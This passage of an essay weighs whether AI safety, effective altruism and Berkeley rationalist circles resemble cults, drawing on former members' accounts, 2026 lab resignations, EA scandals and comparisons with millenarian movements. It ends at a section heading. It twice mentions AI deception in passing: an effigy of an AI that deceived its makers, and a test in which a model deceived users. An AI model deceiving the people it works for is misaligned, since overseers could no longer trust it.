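Part of the writer's case comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict a new idea in detail would already have it. The writer concluded that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are a kind of prophecy. They also thought AGI would need a philosophical breakthrough and wouldn't "sneak up on us". But if nobody can predict discoveries, it is hard to see how the writer can know that this one isn't close, so Popper's argument is a better reason to doubt everyone's timelines than to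 be calm.

The writer described no loss of job or friends. Several replies were about whether the writer had used an AI model to write the post, which they had. The writer had dropped the belief but was still posting on the movement's own forum.

Other people who lose interest in rationalism can join a related community. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, writes that readers who had "outgrown" rationalism, or were curious about things beyond it, gathered around a group of blogs, including his own, that people call "postrationalist". Rao was never a rationalist, but he has many friends who are, and he calls them "friends with footnotes" because he likes them without accepting their basic ideas. A rationalist with friends like Rao can change their mind about AI without losing all their friends.

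Émile Torres made a much sharper break. Torres grew up in an evangelical Christian family, among people who expected the end times. After losing that faith, Torres became a transhumanist and wrote about existential risk, including an introductory book in 2017. By 2021 Torres was publishing attacks on longtermism, and later coined the term TESCREAL with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Torres now argues that effective altruism is a cult.

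Of the people described here, Torres comes closest to what Bromley calls an apostate, a term he uses descriptively and not as an insult. By leaving, Torres lost a place in a small field and potential colleagues among its leading figures. Many effective altruists accuse Torres of misrepresenting them, while Torres says the criticisms rest on what longtermists have written. Because Torres has been both an evangelical and a longtermist, Torres may notice similarities between the two groups' ideas about the future that other people miss, but may also overestimate them.

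### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

In 2015 Jessica Taylor turned down a job at Google and took a lower salary at MIRI, because she liked the people there and thought alignment mattered more. She left in 2017 and published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* in 2021, after Zoe Curzi had written about Leverage.

Taylor enjoyed the research at first. Then, in 2017, leaders at the institute came to expect AGI sooner, and much of the research became secret. She says she and her colleagues were told not to ask one another what they were working on. She thought AGI was probably further off, and someone in the community told her this amounted to claiming she reasoned better than Yudkowsky. People discouraged her from publishing a forecast of when AGI would arrive, saying that discussing this might make it arrive sooner. She came to feel that solving alignment was uniquely her job, and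 that writing the wrong thing could destroy the world.

In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode after taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in hospital and two more in a halfway house, followed by months of severe depression. She was still recovering in 2021.

She nevertheless objects to calling the institute a cult, because the word suggests that normal companies are harmless, and she thinks many of them also harm their employees. She met many of her current friends through the community and doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

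Someone at MIRI replied that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered experiencing. This person also worried that criticism from a former employer would discourage others from speaking. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, was more critical. He alleged that she had left out the influence of a circle around a former head of MIRI, and that this circle encouraged people to distrust MIRI and take drugs. He said he didn't have hard evidence for every point.

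Taylor replied to Alexander in *Occupational Infohazards* that she had taken psychedelics and begun to distrust people around her before she talked much with the man he blamed. She added that two other people who had experienced psychosis and knew the man well said he wasn't the main cause, and that at least two former MIRI employees had become psychotic without having much to do with him. She thought MIRI's secrecy and her work, which included thinking about AIs that torture people, had contributed more.

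Taylor's first post scored above 200 on LessWrong before Alexander commented. By December 2021 it had fallen to 61, while his comment stood at 382. Readers first upvoted a former insider's criticism of a central institution, then largely sided with a commenter who blamed her friends instead. The votes can't establish what causes a psychotic episode, because lost sleep, drugs, frightening work and suspicious friends could all have contributed, and neither Taylor nor Alexander could know what would have happened without any one of them.

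### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon quit his job but still believed that AGI could cause human extinction. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. When he resigned in September, he said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

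He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees there have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by inflating the company's value. He still has shares in OpenAI, so he would profit from the success of the company he accused of acting irresponsibly.

Several colleagues publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here", although he also believes Anthropic is trying its best. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic had not responded when The Next Web published its report.

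Coxon was a whistleblower only in a loose sense. Bromley used the term for someone who gives a regulator evidence of broken rules. Coxon appealed to the public instead, and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He objected to the race itself, and to private companies making this decision alone.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

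Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February, warning that "the world is in peril", and planned to study poetry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quotes one commenter who called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre". Another commenter said that it was a job and he could have resigned in one sentence.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. This is nearly the opposite of what 80,000 Hours has advised for years. Whether he is right depends partly on who would replace the people who leave. If a company can hire someone just as careful, a resignation does little harm to safety and may draw attention to the problem. If the replacement is less careful, the company's models may become more dangerous.

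Whether such fears are a reason to leave also depends on the job. Coxon helped to make models more capable, so by his own beliefs, leaving reduced his contribution to the danger. Hubinger tries to make models safe, so he can share all of Coxon's fears and consistently stay. But he would also lose a salary and colleagues by leaving, and no one can be sure how much such things affect their own reasoning.

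### What people lose

Leaving an AI company can mean giving up a great deal of money, while someone with Taylor's skills could earn more after leaving a safety nonprofit. People on short grants and fellowships probably face the most financial risk if they leave. MATS gives its fellows a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, along with housing and meals, so a fellow who quits halfway may need to find income and housing at the same time.

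Leaving can be harder for foreign workers. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa, the usual kind for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Most AI companies and many safety organisations are in the Bay Area, so a researcher on this visa who resigns in protest may have to choose between going home and applying to the company's competitors, which the researcher may also think are endangering the world. H-1B workers in other fields face the same rule, but they probably don't have this objection to working for a competitor.

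Members often live with their friends. Taylor spent most of her social life in the community, and one of her most important friendships, with a housemate, had formed around a shared interest in psychological self-improvement. She had also grown distant from old friends and family, who didn't understand why her work mattered so much. A person in that position who stops believing has to rebuild several relationships at once, which can be frightening even if nobody threatens them.

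Todd guesses that friendships keep people involved. People may stay because they like their friends or because they are afraid of losing them, and retention rates would look the same either way. A better test is whether friendships survive when someone changes their mind, and the evidence on that is mixed. Rao has kept his rationalist friends for years while disagreeing with them, but Taylor says people around her called a friend crazy because he criticised effective altruism.

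Purpose may be the hardest thing to replace. One rationalist described arguing with a committed effective altruist and starting to feel almost bad about it, because the argument called the man's whole life into question, including a job he had chosen so he could give more money away. If the altruist lost the argument, he would also have to decide what his past sacrifices had been for. People who leave an employer but keep the belief don't have this problem, though they may feel they are deserting.

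### How far to trust former members

The British sociologist Bryan Wilson warned that journalists like apostates' stories, which usually present the teller as a victim, and like them even more if the teller offers to reveal secrets. Chryssides adds in *Moving Out* that hostile former members who write and give interviews about their experience get the most attention, although they are only one type of ex-member.

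The study of former Mormons, which examined 137 stories that people had posted online about leaving the church, gives a more detailed reason for caution. The stories followed much the same pattern. Writers established that they had once been devout, then explained why they had ever believed. Almost half said they had never fully accepted the church's teaching, and about 44% of converts stressed that they had been vulnerable when they joined. Most described feeling out of place first and raised problems with doctrine later, often to justify a break that had already begun.

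The stories may be alike because the experiences were alike, but later writers had probably also read the earlier stories and learned from them what such a story should contain. Taylor says that Curzi's account of Leverage helped prompt her memory, and she organised her own post around it. Curzi's account could have helped her recall things she had suppressed, but it could also have led her to give more weight to whatever matched it. The EA Forum writer who gave up on AI risk now says that a future without catastrophe once seemed boring to them. That may be true, but a person might also say this to explain an old belief they can no longer take seriously.

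The strongest sceptics say that entire accounts by apostates may have nothing to do with real events. They based that conclusion on anti-Catholic stories from the nineteenth century, when American Catholics had few defenders and the public would believe almost anything about them. Rationalists, by contrast, answer their critics at length, usually within hours, so a former member who invented an event would probably be caught.

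People who stay have motives of their own. The sociologist Lewis Carter observed that believers tend to overlook a group's faults, while apostates tend to find faults it doesn't have. Kent and Swanson accuse prominent sociologists of having encouraged researchers since the late 1970s to discount former members' claims, which they consider unscientific. They want researchers to check the claims of current and former members equally closely. In AI safety, the people who stay may have shares, grants or friendships to protect, and some of the Berkeley interviewees admitted they kept quiet for such reasons.

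The most useful testimony is a specific claim that someone else can check, especially if it goes against the speaker's interests. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon embarrassed his employer, so it is good evidence that people inside Anthropic are as worried as Coxon said, though it doesn't show that their worry is justified. The person from MIRI who replied to Taylor accepted that she was reporting honestly, and most of the dispute was about why she became ill. So her description of the secrecy and of what people said to her deserves more confidence than anyone's explanation of her breakdown, including her own.

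## Whether the wider communities meet the criteria for a cult

In December 2025 Émile Torres, a former longtermist and now one of the movement's harshest critics, published an essay titled "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult". Torres (2026) repeated the charge in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* the following September, when Anthropic seemed close to selling shares to the public. That month Maréchal (2026) warned of a "cult of AI" in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, and in October Gyges called AI safety mostly a sex cult. Torres has effective altruists in mind, Gyges a circle in Berkeley, and Maréchal mainly the billionaires who want to build AGI as fast as possible.

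### The case against effective altruism

Torres's September essay, filled out with charges from other critics, gives an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Effective altruists trust the moral judgement of a few leaders who don't live by what they preach.
2. Their doctrine lets people do wrong for the sake of a greater good.
3. They hide embarrassing facts from the public and from ordinary members.
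4. Men with influence in the community have used it to get sex.
5. Money meant for doing good has paid for comfort and for the movement's own growth.
6. Members who criticise the movement suffer for it.
7. A group with these features is a cult.

A political party during a scandal might meet the first six conditions to some degree, but few people would call it a cult. Whether a group is a cult therefore depends largely on how fully it meets each condition, and on whether anyone uses these conditions to control its members.

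### Leaders

In 2012 William MacAskill had lunch with a student, Sam Bankman-Fried. According to Torres, MacAskill became his moral adviser and persuaded him to "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job and donating much of the pay. Bankman-Fried went into finance and then cryptocurrency, and is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. Torres alleges that MacAskill and others knowingly spread a false story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when he had a $35 million penthouse and flew on private jets. Torres also says that MacAskill, who gives away half his income, had up to $10 million to promote his 2022 book and celebrated its release at a restaurant where dinner cost $438 per person.

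Nobody has shown that MacAskill knew the story of the modest billionaire was false. A publicity budget isn't personal income, though this one may have been a poor use of charitable money. Even if MacAskill was a hypocrite, hypocrisy is common among public figures and doesn't show whether their followers can disagree with them.

Defenders answer that members have no leader to obey. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes a movement without a leader or spokesperson, in which the Centre for Effective Altruism supports local groups and conferences but doesn't direct anyone. MacAskill has no power to expel members or decide whom they marry. But having no leader also has dangers. In March 2023 Time magazine reported that people who had left Bankman-Fried's trading firm in 2018 had warned several prominent effective altruists, including MacAskill,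 about his conduct. Members could therefore speak against a powerful man, but their warnings had little effect, and no one in the movement was responsible for acting on them.

Gyges makes a separate argument about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel. In 2023 Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. This is strong evidence of influence, but Yudkowsky lacks a guru's authority over his most powerful readers, who do the opposite of what he asks. Altman, for example, set out to build the technology Yudkowsky wants to stop.

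Brennan replies that Yudkowsky has also kept his distance from community-building. Other people created the solstice ceremony, run the conference campus and organise the workshops. He still has authority that doesn't depend on holding an office, as Jessica Taylor found when someone treated her disagreement with his timelines as a claim to reason better than he does. This authority puts real pressure on a young researcher, though physics students feel something similar when they contradict a Nobel laureate.

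### Doctrine

Torres's second charge also concerns earning to give. In an early academic paper, MacAskill considered people who work for "immoral organizations" and donate their pay. He reasoned that if you turn down a job at a harmful company, someone else will take it, do about as much harm, and probably give less away. Torres takes this to mean that only consequences matter and integrity doesn't.

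Bankman-Fried seems to have thought much like this. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. He said, with some caveats, that he would take the bet and keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 (0.51 × 2), so ten rounds raise it by about 22%. But the chance that anything still exists after ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840, so someone who follows expected value this far accepts near-certain ruin.

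Most effective altruists don't accept such bets. 80,000 Hours has for years told readers that it is nearly always a mistake to take a seriously harmful job for the good it might do, and MacAskill has written against breaking ordinary moral rules for a supposedly greater good. Those warnings evidently didn't stop Bankman-Fried. Effective altruists have most reason to take seriously the part of Torres's case that concerns this risk, because a movement that teaches people to calculate the consequences of their actions has to expect that some will do so badly or dishonestly.

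The charge that everyone shares one doctrine is weaker. In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one idea in the TESCREAL bundle as though they held them all. An effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI without wanting to be a transhumanist. Olvera adds that effective altruist money has helped remove lead from paint, ban pesticides used in suicides, and campaign for more housing in expensive cities. She has no interest in some of the movement's odder research, such as how much insects feel, and leaves it to others.

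Members can also disagree about AI and stay. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the movement's New York conference in October, told AFP that he was sceptical, even slightly put off, when AI became a major cause. He now thinks he was wrong. AI changed enormously in those years, and people who had never met an effective altruist also changed their minds, so pressure from the community need not explain why he changed his.

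### Control of information

Gyges claims that everyone else in AI safety is, in effect, a "smokescreen" for a core group around Yudkowsky. Gyges argues that people who owe their ideas to Yudkowsky play down the connection because he makes them look ridiculous, and that some core members call themselves only "rationalist adjacent".

Yudkowsky is a public figure. Gyges points out that he appears in a documentary on Netflix and in a video that Senator Bernie Sanders posted in March 2026. His essays are free to read, and a new fellow at an AI safety organisation is likely to hear his name within days. It would be serious if newcomers joined without knowing who was behind the organisation, which was one of the worst things about the movement that recruited Amy through yoga classes.

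Some people do understate their ties. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said of effective altruism in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, is a leading effective altruist who works at the company, and Time found deep ties to the movement among its early staff and funders, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Her statement may still be sincere, because people can share friends and many opinions with a movement without feeling that they belong to it. A company preparing to sell shares also has a commercial reason to distance itself from the movement. Gyges's theory has trouble with such cases because it treats both admitting and denying Yudkowsky's influence as confirmation.

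LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk and MIRI's secrecy about its research limited what members could say, but neither stopped them from reading the community's critics.

### Sex

Gyges opens with a remark by "Roon", a pseudonymous senior OpenAI employee, who wrote in September that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their circle were too deep in "their sex cult" for people to take them seriously. In the same exchange, Roon called Yudkowsky a good man who has done much to save the world. Roon works for a company that Yudkowsky wants governments to stop, and cited no incident, witness or victim.

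*Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023) provides better evidence. Alter spoke to seven women connected to the movement, who reported harassment, coercion and sexual assault within it. Most of the men did not answer the accusations in court, so these remain allegations. But a board member of the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism acknowledged soon afterwards that he was one of the men in the article. He apologised and resigned.

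Critics often mention polyamory, having several partners with everyone's knowledge, which is common among Bay Area rationalists. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* lists it with the group houses and the harassment as things that together suggest a cult. The danger comes from overlapping roles, not from polyamory between willing adults, which harms nobody. A programmer can turn down a housemate who asks her out without much trouble, but if he also advises the fund that pays her salary, she may worry that saying no will put her job at risk. Monogamous people can face the same problem, but it will arise more often where colleagues date each other freely.

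Women have reported serious misconduct, and the community's mixing of work and private life probably made it harder for some of them to resist or complain. But "sex cult" usually implies that leaders use doctrine or rank to get sex from followers. Former members allege this about Black Lotus, but nobody has produced good evidence of it for the AI safety field or for effective altruism as a whole.

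### Money

Effective altruism asks a lot of its members, encouraging them to give away at least a tenth of their income. But they typically give to charities that hand out malaria nets or vitamins to strangers, whereas most cult leaders who demand donations keep the money. According to Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, the charities covered by GiveWell's estimate of lives saved received $1.4 billion in donations, or about $4,100 for each life.

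Torres's best-known counterexample is the "castle" Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor house near Oxford. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought it as a conference venue for about £15 million, which The New Atlantis estimated could have saved 3,458 people from malaria. Torres says the movement bought it secretly, and that most members found out from a post Torres wrote in December 2022. Many members were indeed surprised and angry. But the purchase was more quiet than secret, since the *New Yorker* article that Torres quotes about it had already come out in August.

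The figure of 3,458 lives is also based on the whole purchase price, but a buyer who resells a house gets much of the money back, and the charity decided to sell in 2024. If it recovered two thirds of the price, the loss would be roughly 1,150 lives by the same calculation, before running costs. That loss would still be hard to defend for people who reproach others over the price of a holiday.

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. He notes that Manifund, which raises funds for the movement's projects, hired Caroline Ellison, a former executive of Bankman-Fried's trading firm who was convicted of fraud, despite considerable uproar. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health has for years received much more of the money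 than AI. Both could be right, since global health can receive the larger share while the share going to insiders grows.

None of this shows that anyone exploits ordinary members financially. A donor who gives 10% to a malaria charity knows where the money goes and can stop at any time. FTX's customers lost the most money through effective altruism's best-known donor, and hardly any of them were members of these communities.

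### Treatment of critics

When Torres worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2019, a colleague said that "Effective Altruism is the devil". Torres disagreed at the time. The remark suggests that people at one of the main institutes for studying existential risk could be very hostile to the movement and say so to a colleague.

Publishing such views can be harder. In 2021 two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, wrote a paper criticising how it was run and which ideas dominated it. Cremer reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of offending funders. They published anyway, and effective altruists discussed the paper at length on their forum. A commenter on *structural flaws in the ea movement* reminded another critic that the Centre for Effective Altruism has paid people to find fault with the movement.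 But like the prizes for criticism, such payments do little for someone afraid of offending a particular funder.

### An early attempt to guard against the danger

Yudkowsky warned that groups can become cultish in "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", an essay he published in December 2007, before LessWrong existed. He had read an allegation that some Wikipedia administrators were using a secret mailing list to hunt for critics to ban, and he wondered how people could behave like that over an encyclopedia. He argued that people everywhere divide the world into insiders and outsiders, admire their leaders too much and resent dissent. Any group with an unusual goal therefore drifts towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it, even if they aren't especially wicked. He compared this to a house on a hot day, which warms up unless someone keeps the air conditioner running.

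A noble cause therefore gives a group no protection from this, so it is a mistake to ask whether a cause is good enough to be safe. Yudkowsky also thought that cultishness comes in degrees. In a companion essay, he described how a group can become more extreme when its moderate members leave after a disappointment. He compared this to hot water cooling as its fastest molecules escape, except that the group keeps its most fervent members.

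The essay is good evidence that the community's founder didn't set out to build a cult, and it gives readers terms for criticising their own groups. But it advises individuals to watch their own thinking and contains no rules such as "a grant-maker may not date an applicant" or "therapists may not treat their employees". Leverage and the Zizians both emerged among people who could easily have read it. Some readers may even have felt safer than they were because they knew the warning well.

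### Four questions for five groups

The six charges above concern several groups of people, which differ considerably in authority, enclosure, exploitation and how hard it is to leave.

| Group | Authority | Enclosure | Exploitation | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety field | No leader, but a few funders and senior researchers have great influence | Low for most people, high for those who live among colleagues in Berkeley | Insecure contracts; little evidence of abuse | Income, and for some a visa |
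| Effective altruism | No leader; one dominant funder | Low for donors and students, higher for staff | Allegations of sexual misconduct; no sign that leaders live off members' donations | Low, except for staff |
| Berkeley rationalist scene | Prestige without formal power, except in some small groups | High | Serious in a few small groups; allegations elsewhere | Often friends and housing at the same time |
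| Leading AI companies | Powerful chief executives, answerable to boards and courts | High at work, with strict secrecy | Well-paid staff, some poorly paid contractors | Future shares; OpenAI once threatened shares already earned |
| Accelerationists | Popular figures whom nobody has to obey | Very low | Almost no evidence | Almost nothing |

The Berkeley scene comes closest to the popular idea of a cult, mainly because someone there can work, live and spend every evening with people who think AGI may end the world. But no central authority decides who belongs, and a person who falls out with one household can move to another. The scene is better described as a setting in which small controlling groups can form.

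Effective altruism looks very different in most places outside the Bay Area. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of an effective altruism club that students at the University of Pennsylvania had revived. There was cheap pizza, conversations about careers and a harried president working on his slides. An employee of an effective altruist charity who shares a flat with two colleagues has far more to lose by leaving than a student who would lose touch with some acquaintances, so whether the movement meets the criteria for a cult depends on the person.

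The accelerationists hold beliefs as absolute as anyone's. Followers tell people to "accelerate or die" and dismiss doubters as "decels" or "doomers", according to Techdirt. Marc Andreessen, who blamed an "apocalypse cult" after the firebombing of Altman's home, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that preventing AI from saving lives is "a form of murder". Yet most adherents take part by reading and posting online, and they can quit by closing an app. Stark and Bainbridge might have called them an audience cult, the loosest kind and usually the least harmful to its members, though that leaves open whether their ideas harm other people.

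### Life inside the AI companies

The journalist Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees for *Empire of AI* (2025). She describes a company retreat at which Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that had seemed to share human goals but turned out to be deceiving its makers. Staff had also taken up his slogan, "Feel the AGI". Years earlier, Hao reported that employees' pay depended partly on how well they absorbed the company's charter, which commits it to building AGI for the benefit of humanity.

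OpenAI's treatment of departing staff is more revealing than the bonfire, since burning an effigy controls nobody and other companies have chants and mission statements too. In May 2024 journalists discovered that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the clauses. While the policy lasted, OpenAI failed the fourth question more clearly than any effective altruist group, because the threat was deliberate and in writing. The policy ended once the press exposed it, which is also a sign that outsiders could hold the company to account.

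The first question is harder to answer. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and he was back within five days. This could have been loyalty to a charismatic leader, but his departure also put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares at a very high valuation. Many were probably influenced by both, as well as by pressure from colleagues who had already signed. Whatever the employees' reasons, the board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last.

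Anthropic has a strong sense of mission too. When Kevin Roose of The New York Times spent time there in 2023, some employees compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. Dario Amodei regularly addresses the whole company in a session that staff call "Dario Vision Quest", a name he says he tried to resist. However, while working at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Joe Benton publicly agreed with much of what Jacob Coxon said about it, a kind of open dissent that is rare in any company and even rarer in a cult.

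Employees of these companies are among the best-paid workers in the world, so it is difficult to argue that their leaders exploit them. Hao's stronger evidence of exploitation concerns outsiders, such as workers in Kenya who earned a few dollars an hour or less for reading violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could filter it out. Because these workers were contractors rather than members of a group, treating them badly would not show that the company resembles a cult.

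Maréchal uses "AI cult" to mean the AI industry and its owners. She describes believers who expect to create an all-knowing machine, merge their minds with it and eventually replace *Homo sapiens*. She complains that politicians and journalists have adopted the believers' conclusion, that AI will transform everything and everyone else can only adapt, but ignore the stranger beliefs behind it because they seem too bizarre to discuss in polite company. She fears that a few very rich men will act on those beliefs without having to persuade anyone.

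Maréchal's worry is about power over the public, whereas most definitions of a cult concern power over members. A billionaire who wants to upload his mind may be dangerous even if he has no followers. The conclusion also doesn't depend on the strange beliefs, since a person can expect AI to change most jobs from watching what it already does. Maréchal's argument about accountability would be almost as strong without the word "cult".

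### How critics and defenders talk past each other

Olvera's reply to the critics is mostly about export-control specialists and malaria charities. Gyges would probably accept all of it, because Gyges is talking about a few hundred people in Berkeley. A charity's success in Malawi doesn't answer criticism of a group house in California, and we can't use a story about a group house to judge an analyst in Washington who has never visited one.

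Some writers treat the whole network as one unit. Rao calls it the "EA formation" because its institutions now shape the future of AI together. That makes sense for studying influence, since money and ideas flow between Oxford, Berkeley and the companies. But it works badly for studying control, because nobody in one part of the network can tell people in another part how to live, even those who work at institutions the community founded.

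One former student organiser takes a middle position in *The sad decline of effective altruism*, writing that a once wholesome movement has become "entangled with cults". This fits the evidence better than calling effective altruism itself a cult. It also raises the fair question of why the movement's leaders went on funding, hiring from or socialising with groups after others had raised concerns.

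### The label in the politics of autumn 2026

In the days after Coxon's resignation, several heads of AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump took this as an attack on his programme. On September 14 he called the fear of AI a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted regulation and would handicap the United States against China.

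The next week, a memo circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a political adviser outside the White House staff wrote it to portray effective altruism as a cultish fringe and Dario Amodei as one of its founders. Amodei has repeatedly said he isn't a member. The adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The New York Post called it a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

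These complaints are about unpopular values. Many admirers of effective altruism would happily agree that it gives more weight to foreigners and shrimp than most people do. The complaints don't cover who gives orders, who profits or what happens to people who leave. The memo's author used "cult" in something close to the sociologists' old sense, and could count on readers to take it as an accusation of abuse.

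The label was useful to an administration that opposes regulation because worry about AI was spreading well beyond these communities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Mocking that many voters is much harder than attacking a movement whose members are 70% left-leaning, 69% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32, and suggesting that the worry comes from them.

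The attacks came from the left as well as the right. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite took up effective altruism because it justified hoarding wealth. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complained that the movement is too close to AI companies, while Sacks accused it of trying to restrict them. Each description fits some effective altruists, because some work for the companies and others lobby against them.

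Singer replied that Trump's approval rating was minus 26, while most people familiar with effective altruism support it. Popularity doesn't show whether a group mistreats its members, though citing it may be good politics. People who already know about a movement are also more likely to like it. Robinson saw the attention as a chance to explain the movement better, and said it was growing again after the difficult years that followed FTX's collapse.

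### Why a convenient label can be partly accurate

The administration's interest in discrediting AI safety is a reason to suspect its motives, but it doesn't clear effective altruists of wrongdoing. The accusations should still be checked. Bankman-Fried, whom the memo mentions, did commit fraud, and women had described harassment three years before any official took an interest in the movement.

People's motives affect which facts they choose and how far they stretch them. Critics who want to block regulation have reason to talk about the Berkeley community and to leave out that many people who fear AI have never heard of it. Defenders also select facts. Robinson runs an organisation that depends on the movement's reputation, and Singer helped to found the movement.

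Duncan gives a better reason for bringing up the community's past: its alumni are now asking the public to trust them on AI. If forecasters ask voters to rely on their judgement, it is fair to look at how their circle handled Bankman-Fried or Leverage. That history matters much less if they offer evidence that anyone can check, such as a test in which a model deceived its users. In either case, the history doesn't support Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, because bad behaviour in a Berkeley group house has no bearing on how dangerous a superintelligence would be.

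Political attacks may also change the communities they describe. A member who doubts a colleague's conduct might keep quiet for fear that the White House would use the story in another attack. Moderates who dislike the publicity can drop the label and leave, making the remaining group smaller and more committed, much as Yudkowsky predicted in his essay comparing such groups to cooling water. Robinson's full conference in New York suggests that this hasn't yet happened to effective altruism.

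## Comparisons with religion and end-of-the-world movements

How a group treats its members doesn't show what kind of belief they hold. Many Christians expect Jesus to return in their lifetime, yet most of them have ordinary jobs and could change churches without losing much. Black Lotus, whose former members allege that its leader manipulated and abused them, came much closer to the popular idea of a cult, but its teaching was about selfish motives, not the end of the world. People who fear AGI could therefore hold a belief very like a religious doctrine without being in a cult, and that belief might still be true.

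### Varieties of millenarianism

Millenarianism is the expectation that the world will soon be totally transformed, by catastrophe, salvation or both. The word comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. The sociologist James Hughes surveyed its forms in "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic. Hughes is a transhumanist, and Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence*, so the comparison with religion doesn't come only from hostile outsiders.

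Hughes takes three types of millennialist from Christian theology. Premillennialists think the world will get much worse until a redeemer puts it right, and that nothing people do can change the timing. The followers of William Miller, an American who calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in the 1840s, were premillennialists. Post-millennialists think people must first build a better world themselves, a belief that inspired campaigns against slavery and alcohol. Amillennialists think the new age has already begun in some institution, such as the Church, even though bad things still happen.

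All three forms of millennialism have secular versions. A Marxist who expects capitalism to collapse by itself resembles a premillennialist, while one who thinks a revolutionary party must bring about the collapse resembles a postmillennialist. People who expect AGI divide in a similar way. Someone who thinks nobody can slow AI down resembles a premillennialist, and someone who expects a wonderful future only if researchers solve alignment first is more like a postmillennialist.

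Most millenarians expect a happy ending, at least for the righteous. Even in the Norse myth of Ragnarok, where gods and humans perish, a new earth appears and a few survivors live on it in peace. Hughes says that the idea of an end with nothing after it became popular only in modern times, especially after the invention of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a catastrophe of this modern kind, in which the people who believe the prediction would die along with everyone else.

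He also lists four ways millenarian thinking can distort people's judgement. It can make them too optimistic, too pessimistic, fatalistic, or messianic, meaning they believe that a particular person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world. None of these attitudes is always wrong. He thinks, for example, that people had every reason to be terrified during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, although no war followed.

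By this test, the Singularity Institute was more messianic in its early years, when a handful of people planned to build the AI that would save everyone, than it is today as MIRI, which asks governments to stop the technology. Hughes considers a lack of interest in politics a common symptom of millenarian thinking, and MIRI's campaign for a treaty shows the opposite. He also warned that violence becomes more likely when believers give particular scientists or companies a special role in the end of the world, and he preferred rules that cover whole fields of technology. The attack on Sam Altman's home may be an example of the violence he warned about. Yudkowsky responded that only law can prevent extinction, which is close to what Hughes recommended.

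### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

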